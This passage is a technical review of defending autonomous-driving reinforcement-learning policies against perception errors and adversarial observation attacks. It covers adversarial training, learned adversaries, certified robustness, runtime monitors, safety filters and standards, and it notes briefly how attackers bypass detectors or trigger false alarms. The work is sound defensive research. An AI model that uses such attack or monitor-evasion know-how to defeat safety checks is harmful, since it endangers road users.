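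Another problem with counting miles is that repeating a route adds them quickly but may add few of the rare situations that matter most. Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even after those trips, Uber had not corrected the way its software handled a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

Waymo says that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. A car can be safer overall and still have a dangerous weakness around school buses or construction zones. Crash statistics also exclude violations that injure nobody, including every school-bus violation in Waymo's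 recall filing.

A fair comparison must also include the rate at which human drivers commit those violations, which isn't zero. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the stopped school bus.

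## Training driving policies to withstand perception errors

Developers can prepare a policy for perception errors by exposing it to false observations during training. The oldest method is adversarial training, which comes from image classification. The network trains on both normal inputs and inputs altered by an attack. In Goodfellow's tests with handwritten digits, this training greatly reduced errors under attack.

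Early attempts to use the method in DRL did much worse. In the video game Pong, scores run from −21 to +21. By altering frames during training, Behzadan and Munir raised their policy's score under attack from −21 to only −5, according to Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the SA-MDP in 2020.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method themselves, attacking half the frames during training and changing each pixel by at most one brightness step. The resulting policy scored −21 under attack, the same as an ordinary policy. Without an attack it scored 10.1, compared with 21 for the ordinary policy. Performance fell further on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An ordinary policy earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack, and a policy trained under constant attack earned 6.

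One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has no labels. A classifier can still learn the right answer from an altered picture of a stop sign because the picture keeps its correct label. A driving policy only receives a reward for the action it took, so if an attack makes it crash on nearly every trip early in training, it has few successes to learn from.

### Penalising changes in the action

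Zhang and colleagues got better results by leaving the training observations unchanged and adding a regulariser, a term in the training loss that penalises the policy for acting differently when the observation is slightly wrong. The regulariser follows from their limit on how much value the policy can lose, which shrinks as the policy's action probabilities become more stable.

For a policy with continuous actions, let μ(s) be the average action in state s and σ the size of the random variation around it. B(s) is again the set of false states that the adversary may choose from. The regulariser is:

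penalty = ½ × sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of [(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ]²

The training algorithm multiplies this penalty by a weight κ and adds it to the ordinary loss. As an illustration, suppose that a policy sets the car's acceleration from the gap to the vehicle ahead, and that each extra metre raises the acceleration by w = 1.5 metres per second squared. The measured gap may be wrong by up to 2 metres, σ is 1 and κ is 0.1. One update then works as follows:

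1. The car drives in a simulator with correct observations. In one recorded state, the gap is 20 metres and the policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared.
2. The algorithm looks for the false gap between 18 and 22 metres that changes the action most. At 22 metres, the policy would accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, a change of 3. (At 18 metres, the change is just as large in the other direction.)
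3. The penalty for this state is ½ × 3² = 4.5.
4. The penalty grows with w at a rate of w × 2², or 6. After multiplying by κ and a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm lowers w by 0.06, to 1.44.
5. The same 2-metre error now changes the action by 2.88 instead of 3.

The ordinary loss may push w back up in the same update, because a car that responds to the gap avoids collisions. Over many updates, w settles where the upward and downward pushes balance. If κ is too large, w approaches zero and the car ignores the vehicle ahead.

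The second step is harder in a deep network. The difference between the two actions is smallest when the false state equals the true one, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the search. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or used a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with simpler functions to calculate an upper bound on the difference. Reducing that bound also limits the actual difference.

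With this regulariser, a Pong policy scored 21 both with and without an attack. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, the lowest reward under attack rose from 884 to 6,074, and the reward without an attack also improved. On Hopper, the lowest reward under attack rose only from 733 to about 1,400, far below the roughly 3,500 that the policy earned without an attack.

### Practice against a learned adversary

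A smoother network doesn't solve every problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) with an agent that used no neural network and moved around a small grid by looking up the best action for each square. When an adversary shifted its observed position by one square, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap. A policy with a simple memory of earlier observations and actions almost eliminated the problem, because a single false position is less misleading when the agent has a record of where it has just been.

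The researchers then trained agents against an adversary that learned alongside them. The adversary is a second network whose reward is the negative of the agent's. The algorithm trains the adversary while the agent is fixed, then trains the agent while the adversary is fixed, and repeats. The agent therefore faces new attacks as it learns to handle the old ones.

The table shows results for two simulated walking robots. Each reward under attack is the lowest across six types of attack, and each row describes the agent with median robustness out of 21 trained. A negative reward means the robot moved backwards.

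| Training method | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| SA-MDP regulariser only | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

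Memory helped only when the agent also trained against an adversary. On HalfCheetah, using the regulariser alone halved the reward when there was no attack, while combining all three methods preserved most of it. The combination also earned the highest reward under attack on both robots, but none of these tests involved driving.

The learned adversary also exposed weaknesses in the earlier defence. It reduced the regularised Ant agent's reward to 2,511, whereas the strongest attack from 2020 had reduced it to 3,412.

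### Two methods for a left turn

Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University and their collaborators adapted these ideas to driving in two methods, IGCARL and CARRL. They tested both on the unprotected left turn in SUMO, the traffic simulator used in the earlier attack experiments. The policy receives the same kind of list as in those experiments (26 numbers for CARRL) and controls only the car's acceleration.

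Both methods give the driver and the adversary separate goals. As in the earlier timed attack, the adversary earns a reward only for a collision, so it gains nothing by merely slowing the car down. The driver's reward increases with speed and drops by 1 for a collision.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented IGCARL. Its adversary can disturb every step and learns to plan several steps ahead. At each step it picks an acceleration, then calculates a small change to the observation that will make the driver choose it. The driver has to satisfy two constraints:

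- **Collision risk.** When the observation is correct, the driver's action must have a low estimated risk of collision. The estimate comes from the adversary's own Q-function, which predicts collisions because they are the adversary's only reward.
- **Consistency.** The driver's action must stay close to the same value when the observation is false.

The first constraint exists because a policy trained with false observations may start to misread correct ones. For example, it might accelerate into a turn even though the observation correctly shows an approaching car.

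The paper's headline claim is that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent. This is a relative figure for one condition, in which the attack could change each number by up to 0.05. In that condition, IGCARL completed 87.2 per cent of turns and DARRL, an earlier robust method, completed 68.2 per cent, 19 percentage points fewer. When the limit was 0.01, IGCARL completed 96 per cent and three of the six other methods did slightly better, so the claim doesn't hold there.

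With a limit of 0.03, IGCARL completed only 74.5 per cent of turns, fewer than with 0.05. This is unexpected, because an attacker with the larger limit can make every change allowed under the smaller one. If the same driver faced both attacks, the attacker with the larger limit must have missed some of the most harmful changes, and the true worst case is below 87.2 per cent.

### Saving the attack for critical moments

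In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argued that constant attacks are unrealistic and make a policy learn mostly from disturbed driving. In their method, CARRL, the adversary can disturb at most five of the 30 steps in a trip. At each step, it decides whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for, knowing how many attacks it has left. This limit gives it an incentive to save attacks for moments when a wrong action is likely to cause a crash.

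This leaves few disturbed steps to train on. A batch of 64 steps drawn at random from all recorded driving would contain at most about 11 from an attack. CARRL stores disturbed and undisturbed steps in two separate replay buffers and draws 32 steps from each for every batch, so the policy trains on more disturbed steps while still learning from normal traffic.

CARRL also has a consistency constraint, which limits how much a disturbance can change the probabilities of the driver's possible actions. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose average over disturbed steps must stay below 0.1. For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, a divergence of 0.1 means that the average action has moved by about 0.45 standard deviations. The algorithm raises the constraint's weight when the average divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is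 low enough. The SA-MDP regulariser has a fixed weight and searches for the worst disturbance in every recorded state, whereas CARRL applies its constraint only where the adversary attacked.

The table shows how often the car crashed under attack. SAC_Lag, which trains with a safety constraint but without attacks, had the lowest collision rate of the six baselines in all three conditions.

| Largest change to each number | CARRL | SAC_Lag | Difference |
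|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.67% | 31.83% | 28.16 points |
| 0.05 | 4.40% | 50.50% | 46.10 points |
| 0.07 | 38.67% | 61.33% | 22.66 points |

The collision rate of 3.67 per cent therefore applies to the weakest of the three attacks. The paper's introduction pairs it with a reduction of 46.1 per cent, but that figure comes from the 0.05 condition. The abstract's "at least 22.66%" is the reduction in percentage points under the strongest attack, equivalent to a relative reduction of 37 per cent. CARRL still crashed in more than a third of trips under that attack.

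The improvement is large even with those corrections, and it varied little between training runs. But CARRL was trained against this type of attack, while most baselines were not trained against any. Its protection also weakened quickly, since raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.07 multiplied the collision rate by almost nine.

The published results don't show whether CARRL is better than IGCARL, because Wei and colleagues didn't use IGCARL as a baseline and the two studies used different attacks. Even DARRL, which was tested in both, completed 68.2 per cent of turns in one study and 42.2 per cent in the other at the same limit of 0.05.

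### The cost of caution

Some of CARRL's advantage may come from driving more slowly. Without an attack, CARRL and PPO, a policy trained with a standard algorithm, both completed every turn, but CARRL averaged 10.98 metres per second and PPO averaged 12.97. At maximum braking, the car stops in about 7.9 metres from CARRL's average speed and 11.1 metres from PPO's, so CARRL has more room to recover from any error.

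Under the strongest attack, SAC_Lag crashed much more often than CARRL even though their average speeds were nearly the same (11.42 and 11.28 metres per second), so speed doesn't fully explain the differences in crash rates. Testing PPO with a lower speed limit would help separate the effect of slow driving from that of better responses to false observations.

A cautious car can also fail to get through the junction. Wei and colleagues removed the five-step limit on attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained under constant attack. They report that CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower and its success rate 6.5 per cent lower. If these are percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons, the share of trips that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn was about 33 percentage points higher for CARRL.

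Hesitating is better than crashing, but on a real street a car that hesitates in the middle of a left turn can block oncoming traffic and lead other drivers to take risks. Safety tests should therefore report unfinished trips as well as collisions. IGCARL sacrificed less performance for its robustness. Without an attack, it averaged 12.57 metres per second, compared with 13.12 for the fastest policy in its study.

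### What a certificate guarantees

A policy that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger attack. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that covers every change to the policy's input up to a stated size. Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' regularised Pong policy scored 21 under attack, but only the version trained with the convex relaxation came with a proof that no permitted change could alter any of its actions. In the game RoadRunner, the same method could certify only 47.5 per cent of actions.

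*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) adds a certified defence to an already trained policy. The policy estimates a Q-value for each action, and the defence calculates the lowest value each estimate could have if the true state were anywhere within a set distance of the observation. The car then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value.

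To calculate that lowest value, the researchers bound the network from below with a linear function. If the function's weight for input i is Aᵢ and that input may be wrong by up to εᵢ, then:

guaranteed value = value of the linear function at the observation − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

The last term is the same kind of sum used to show how tiny changes to an image add up, except that each input can have its own error limit. Suppose the estimated value of driving on is 5 and falls by 0.8 for each metre that an obstacle is closer than observed, while the value of braking is 4 and falls by 0.1 per metre. If the observed distance may be wrong by up to 1 metre, the guaranteed values are 4.2 for driving on and 3.9 for braking, so the car drives on. If it may be wrong by up to 3 metres, the guaranteed values are 2.6 and 3.7, so the car brakes.

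In a simulation with a robotic vehicle and one other moving agent, a larger error allowance led to fewer collisions under noise and attack. The vehicle moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could choose from only 11 directions, which is far simpler than driving in traffic. The follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also found fewer collisions and examined how conservative the method makes the policy.

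The guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the return. If the network overestimates the value of continuing to drive because its training included no similar street, the guarantee contains the same error. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has produced the correct Q-function, which is unlikely for a complicated task.

A guarantee that every action stays the same can also be too strict, because it fails if a single unimportant action might change, such as a move in Pong while the ball is far away. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead certifies the total reward over a whole episode. Its policy adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting, which partly masks the adversary's changes.

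Let p be the chance that the policy's total reward passes some threshold without an attack. The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all its squared changes. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

chance of passing the threshold under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

If p is 99 per cent, the guarantee is 91 per cent when B equals σ and 63 per cent when B is twice σ. The guarantee holds even against an adversary that adapts to the policy's earlier actions. In Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what an undefended policy achieved under attack.

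A similar guarantee for driving would need far too much noise. CARRL's adversary can change 26 numbers by up to 0.05 each at each of five steps, a budget of up to 0.57. The 91 per cent guarantee would then require σ to be 0.57 too. If a value of 1 represented 200 metres, the noise would typically move other vehicles by more than 100 metres.

The problem is worse for camera images. For images of 224 by 224 pixels at ten frames per second, changing every input by one brightness step for a minute requires a budget of about 37. The noise would then have to be 37 times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the picture. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same trade-off in its experiments. More noise made policies more robust, but too much lowered their reward.

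*CROP* (2021) offers both kinds of certificate, one for the action in a single state and one for the total reward when an attacker can change every observation by a limited amount. Its test environments include a simple motorway simulation.

| Method | What it guarantees | Changes covered | Period covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, convex relaxation | The chosen action stays the same | Up to one brightness step per pixel in the Atari tests | One decision | Extra calculation in training; many actions may remain uncertified |
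| Lütjens and colleagues | A lower limit on the network's own value estimate | A separate error limit for each input | One decision | Extra calculation while driving; more cautious actions |
| Kumar and colleagues | A lower limit on the total reward | One budget for all changes together | A whole episode | Noise in every observation |
| *CROP* | The action stays the same, or a lower limit on the total reward | A limited change at every step | One decision or a whole episode | Smoothing, which can reduce performance |

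### Smooth policies and missing vehicles

Most of these methods try to keep the policy's action stable when the observation changes slightly. But a stable policy isn't necessarily safe, since one that always accelerates is perfectly stable. In the IGCARL experiments, a policy trained with the standard algorithm TD3 appeared to be the most stable baseline when the researchers slightly changed five sampled observations. Yet it completed only 5.3 per cent of turns under the multi-step attack with a limit of 0.05.

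Fan and colleagues concluded that "local smoothness does not guarantee overall robustness". TD3 is an imperfect example because it completed only 74.4 per cent of turns even when it wasn't under attack, so some of its failures weren't caused by false observations. But small shifts in the action can also add up over several steps until the car can't avoid a collision, and a test of single observations doesn't detect this.

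Training on small errors may not prepare a policy for large ones. IGCARL and CARRL trained on changes of a few hundredths to each number. Suppose distances are scaled so that 1 represents 200 metres, and a vehicle the detector misses is listed as 200 metres away. If it is actually 20 metres away, the error is 0.9, about 13 times the largest change in the CARRL tests. Heavy fog could cause such errors for minutes at a time, while CARRL's training limits the adversary to five steps per trip.

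Developers could raise the limit until it includes missing vehicles, but a policy that acts only on the current list would then have to treat every empty road as possibly occupied. Memory would help if the detector had just found a vehicle and then lost it. A vehicle that the detector never found would be in neither the list nor the memory, so the car would need another sensor or a separate runtime monitor to notice it.

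## Checking perception and actions while the car drives

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a car's inputs or planned actions while the car drives. Developers can add one without retraining the policy, and it may catch errors that did not occur in training. Cars can also carry redundant sensors and have a fallback, such as a safe stop, for when something goes wrong.

| Protection | Input | Decision rule | How it fails |
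|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of abnormal inputs or behaviour | Sensor data, or activity inside a network | Raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold | A wrong input can look normal, and an unusual one can be harmless |
| Redundant sensors | Camera, lidar and radar data | Respond when one sensor, or a majority, finds an obstacle | The same conditions defeat several sensors |
| Action filter | The proposed action and an estimate of the surroundings | Replace an action that breaks a safety rule | The estimate is wrong |
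| Fallback | An alarm or a fault | Slow down, pull over or stop | Stopping there is dangerous |

### Detectors and their thresholds

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues describe a detector, built at the University of Cagliari, for attacks on a DRL policy that drives on a simulated motorway. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses one of five actions. Its network has two layers of 256 units, and the detector uses the outputs of all 512. The detector learns from 500 samples of normal driving what these outputs usually look like, then scores how unusual each new set is. If the score passes a threshold, the car takes a "failsafe" action instead of the policy's choice.

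The researchers tested whether 11 standard scoring methods, none of them trained on attacks, could tell normal steps from attacked ones. The attacks forced the policy to keep braking, accelerating or changing lanes. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, eight methods scored 1.00 against the strongest version of every attack, and the weakest scored about 0.90.

The test of crash rates is less convincing, because the detector could prevent almost every crash by stopping almost every drive. Pintor and colleagues set the threshold so that 10 per cent of normal steps caused a false alarm, and they ended each drive at the first alarm, assuming that the car had stopped safely in an emergency lane. A drive lasts up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent, 98.5 per cent of full-length normal drives would contain at least one.

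Most methods separated the samples so well that a stricter threshold would probably have worked too. But the test included only 1,000 normal samples. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or one false alarm every 33 seconds at ten checks a second. The attacks were also not designed to avoid the detector. Pintor and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner (2017), who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

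Other detectors examine the camera image. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains on normal images, so it should rebuild an altered one less accurately. The detector raises an alarm if the average squared difference between the camera image and the rebuilt one exceeds 0.035. It protects a lane-following network that learned by imitation, not a DRL policy.

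The paper concludes that such detectors can find any type of perturbation attack, but averaging the error over the image is a reason to doubt this. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a printed pattern that covers 1 per cent of the image can add at most 0.01 to the average error, even if the autoencoder gets every pixel in the pattern completely wrong. An unfamiliar but harmless street could raise the error across the whole image and cause a false alarm.

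Neither method deals well with a missed pedestrian, because the policy then receives what looks like an empty street, one of its most normal inputs. The monitor in *TRIM* (2026) looks for signs of such misses in a lidar detector's internal activity over several scans, and it distinguished failures better than a matched monitor that used single scans. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that earlier monitors of this kind rely entirely on the detector's own signals. Such a monitor cannot detect the miss if the detector's features contain no trace of the pedestrian. The paper's own monitor adds knowledge from a foundation model, a large network with general training.

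A monitor can also watch the whole driving system. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested one on Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA simulator. It learns how signals from different modules develop before a collision, and developers then retrain it on simulated situations where its predictions were wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it raised the share of dangerous frames detected by up to 37.8 percentage points. The median warning time was 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, longer than the roughly 2.1 seconds a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs to stop. But half of the warnings gave less time than the median, and at ten frames a second a 5 per cent rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is too often for a car to brake hard each time.

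### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent and the car brakes whenever any sensor detects someone, it will miss one pedestrian in a million. It will also brake for every sensor's false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove many of those false alarms, but the car would then miss about three pedestrians in 10,000.

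Whether the sensors fail independently matters more than the voting rule. If heavy snow or some other condition makes all three sensors fail in one of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the car will miss at least one pedestrian in 1,000, even if multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates gives a lower figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this kind of common cause among the ways a monitor can fail. The cause can be a shared system such as GPS, or situations that are difficult for more than one sensor. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) makes it a design principle that the main driving system and its supervisor should avoid common causes of failure.

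Besides different sensors, the supervisor therefore needs its own processing path from raw data to a decision, and preferably separate computing and power. Fusion software can undo the benefit of a second sensor, for example when a camera-and-radar detector discards radar points that match nothing in the image. Separately trained networks may still share weaknesses.

A monitor can be simpler than the system it checks. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) combines checks on the sensors with checks on whether the perception output is plausible. The paper reports high precision and recall in detecting the most relevant perception errors, but the monitor leaves the car's response to other components.

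### A filter with the wrong list

An action filter checks each command before the car carries it out. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, developed one that keeps a car within the edges of the road. Let h be the distance between the car and the edge. The filter chooses the steering and acceleration closest to the policy's proposal that satisfy, with the settings in their tests:

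predicted change in h over the next 0.05 seconds ≥ −0.1 × h

The car may therefore cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the edge in each step. At 1 metre from the edge, it may move up to 10 centimetres closer, and at 20 centimetres, up to 2 centimetres.

The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained reinforcement-learning policy. In four simulated road layouts, it averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions with the road edge per 30-second run without the filter, and none with it. However, the simulation supplied the edge's true position, and the filter ignored other vehicles. The simulated vehicle was a 16-centimetre model that could brake at up to 40 metres per second squared, compared with about 9 for the Uber car in the police tests at Tempe. Xu and colleagues warn that a sudden narrowing of the road can leave the filter with no permitted action, especially if the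 car's controls are limited.

The street with the parked van shows what happens when the filter receives false information. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 7.1 metres to stop. The filter brakes whenever an object in the car's path is closer than 10.1 metres, which is the stopping distance plus a 3-metre margin. A pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead, so the filter should brake, but the detector misses the pedestrian and the nearest object in its list is a parked car 40 metres away. The policy proposes driving on, and the filter allows it. Tripling the margin would not help, because the filter uses the same list as the policy, and the pedestrian is missing from it.

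Filters are more useful when the car has detected the hazard but the policy responds badly. For example, an explicit rule against entering standing water might have stopped the Waymo car that detected floodwater in April 2026 but drove on.

A filter can also limit speed where someone may be hidden. Waymo says its car detected a girl in Santa Monica immediately and slowed from 17 to less than 6 miles per hour before hitting her, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). If so, a better detector could have helped little, but a filter that kept the car slower beside double-parked cars could have helped more.

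### Making the planner prove that the road is clear

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a traditional safety controller doesn't solve the perception problem because it still depends on the car's main perception system. Giving the controller its own simple perception system creates a different problem. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (doesn't intervene needlessly) and sensitive (prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they doubt that a conventional design can be all three.

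A lidar monitor might brake the car when 10 per cent of the laser points come from something close. In snow, the flakes may then stop the car on an empty road, while a motorcycle may fill less than 10 per cent of the view and go undetected. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent reduces the false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real obstacles. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would help, but it may be too complex to verify.

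Jackson and colleagues instead require the main system to supply evidence for each action. To continue driving, it must select lidar points that show a clear path far enough ahead, and the monitor checks that these points cover the path densely enough. In the van example, the laser beams that hit the pedestrian stop at 9 metres. The main system can't supply points from farther away in that part of the view, so its evidence has a gap and the monitor blocks the action, even though the detector missed the pedestrian. In light snow, the system can select points from beams that passed between the flakes.

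The researchers tested the idea on a model race car and formally verified a lidar checker. Each sensor signs its data, so faulty software can't add fake points. A signature doesn't help if an attacker sends false laser pulses into the sensor, because the sensor will sign the resulting data too. Lidar evidence also can't show whether a traffic light is red.

### Allowing for perception errors

Another approach builds the detector's error rate into the filter. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The filter, called a shield in this research, allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. For example, if the set includes both an empty street and a street with a pedestrian, the car can't keep driving.

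Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use the probability of each state and the history of observations. They estimate a range for each error rate from labelled data, work out which beliefs about the true state are plausible, and apply this rule:

allow action a if: minimum over plausible beliefs b of Σₛ b(s) × safe(s, a) ≥ β

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and safe(s, a) is 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 10 per cent of approaches to the van and, judging from the data, the detector misses between 15 and 25 per cent of these pedestrians. If the detector has no false alarms and its list is empty, the chance that a pedestrian is there is between 1.6 and 2.7 per cent. The probability that driving on is safe is therefore between 0.973 and 0.984, so the shield allows it if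 β is 0.95 and blocks it if β is 0.99.

The researchers tested this with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, though not on roads. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera, 25.5 per cent of runs failed with the strictest version of the shield, and another 21.5 per cent got stuck because the shield blocked every action. With a simpler version that used single estimates instead of ranges, 35.5 per cent failed and 15.5 per cent got stuck. In a grid with obstacles, the strictest version reduced failures from 16 to 6 per cent but raised stuck runs from 52 to 80 per cent.

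The shield's safety guarantee weakens with time. If the permitted actions are always safe when the state estimate is right, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least βᴴ. With β at 0.95, this lower bound is 36 per cent for 20 steps and practically zero for the 600 decisions in a minute of driving. The actual results were better than the bound, but they don't prove that the shield will keep the car safe.

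*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) changes the state estimate instead of the action. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had led to safety violations, the correction kept the car safe in 73 per cent and added only 2.8 per cent to the average completion time. It couldn't keep the car safe in the other 27 per cent, where its model of the perception errors didn't fully fit.

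### When stopping is the hazard

After an alarm, the car must switch to a safer action. A planned stop on a quiet street may be enough, but a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. Suppose one car is following another, both are travelling at 25 metres per second, and both can brake equally hard. If the first car brakes and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels 37.5 metres before it starts to brake. It will hit the first car if the gap between them was shorter than that.

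One of the three attacks in the Cagliari tests made the car stop in its lane, and Pintor and colleagues note that this raises the risk of other vehicles hitting it. If the fallback is an immediate stop, an attacker may get the same result by triggering a false alarm in the detector. Pulling over is safer, but the car must first find a clear space, possibly using the perception system that caused the alarm.

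Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car wait for confirmation, but waiting leaves less distance to brake, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe. Handing control to a person also has problems. Jackson and colleagues point out that people become less alert when they only supervise, and in Austin a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

### Waymo's validation layer

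Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every path the company's driving software proposes. Waymo says the system applies physical limits and traffic laws, uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say whether it has its own perception. If it relies on the objects the main system detects, it has the same weakness as the filter in the van example. Waymo also gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so needlessly, or what it misses. Because the layer itself uses AI, it may be harder to verify than the simple checker that Jackson and colleagues propose.

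No independent test of the layer appears to be public. The outside analyses that support Waymo's overall safety claims cover the whole car, so they can't show how much the layer contributes. The 2026 incidents suggest that the layer has gaps, since Waymo had already described a separate onboard check in December 2025. On 19 November 2026, the company filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The other followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

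A layer that enforces traffic laws should stop a car from driving in a closed lane. Either the layer had no information that the lane was closed, its rules didn't cover the situation, or its check failed. Investigators would need the layer's inputs and decisions from those drives to tell which.

### Standards for a network without a full specification

Engineers normally verify a component against a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for a perception network because no list of rules defines every image that contains a pedestrian. Under safety standards, developers therefore start by identifying what could go wrong with the car, then provide evidence that they have controlled the risk.

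*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares the main standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, as when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in snow. Neither explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks.

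ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Together these determine how strict the development process must be. One limitation that Pavlitska and colleagues assess is poor generalisation, when a network fails on data unlike its training data:

- **Hazard:** the car fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions and hits it.
- **Severity:** the collision could kill someone.
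- **Exposure:** this depends on how often the car meets such conditions. A city with regular snow gives a different answer from Phoenix.
- **Controllability:** this is the chance that a person can still prevent the harm. For adversarial attacks, the researchers choose C3, the worst rating, because a driverless car has no driver to take over. The same reasoning applies to a missed pedestrian.
- **Safety goal:** the car should reliably detect and classify objects in varied and previously unseen situations.

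Pavlitska and colleagues say they based their ratings on their own judgment instead of incident data. They also make different assumptions about the driver in different ratings. They give false obstacles a milder C2 because a driver might regain control, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do that.

The safety goal is hard to test because no finite set of tests can include every unseen situation. Road miles provide only limited evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. They also note that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, but with many versions of its software.

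ISO standards are not laws in themselves. California and NHTSA used their powers against Waymo in November 2026 because of how its cars had behaved. Regulators can use these powers to restrict a car after a failure, but that is not the same as approving its monitor in advance.

### A policy that changes what the monitor meets

Developers usually measure a monitor's error rate on recorded drives, but a new policy may take the car into different situations. Suppose a monitor catches 99.5 per cent of perception failures at long range and 60 per cent at short range. If 1 per cent of the recorded failures happen at short range, the monitor catches 99.1 per cent overall. If a new policy drives closer to parked vehicles and the short-range share rises to 20 per cent, the monitor catches only 91.6 per cent, although neither it nor the perception network has changed.

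Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each state. Those estimates stay valid if the policy visits some states more often, but not if snow or a new camera changes the error rates. Each rate is given as a range to allow for limited data, and the guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within those ranges. The method also needs a short list of possible states. Its strictest version was too slow for their largest test problem, which had only 344 states.

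The monitor's interventions also change later inputs. If a filter brakes halfway through a left turn, the policy has to continue from a position it may never have reached in training. A policy trained with the filter on may learn to rely on it for braking and become more dangerous when the filter fails. Closed-loop tests therefore need to include the monitor, the fallback and attackers who know how the monitor works. Developers also have to repeat the tests after updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that a monitor can become outdated when the sensors or the car's surroundings change.
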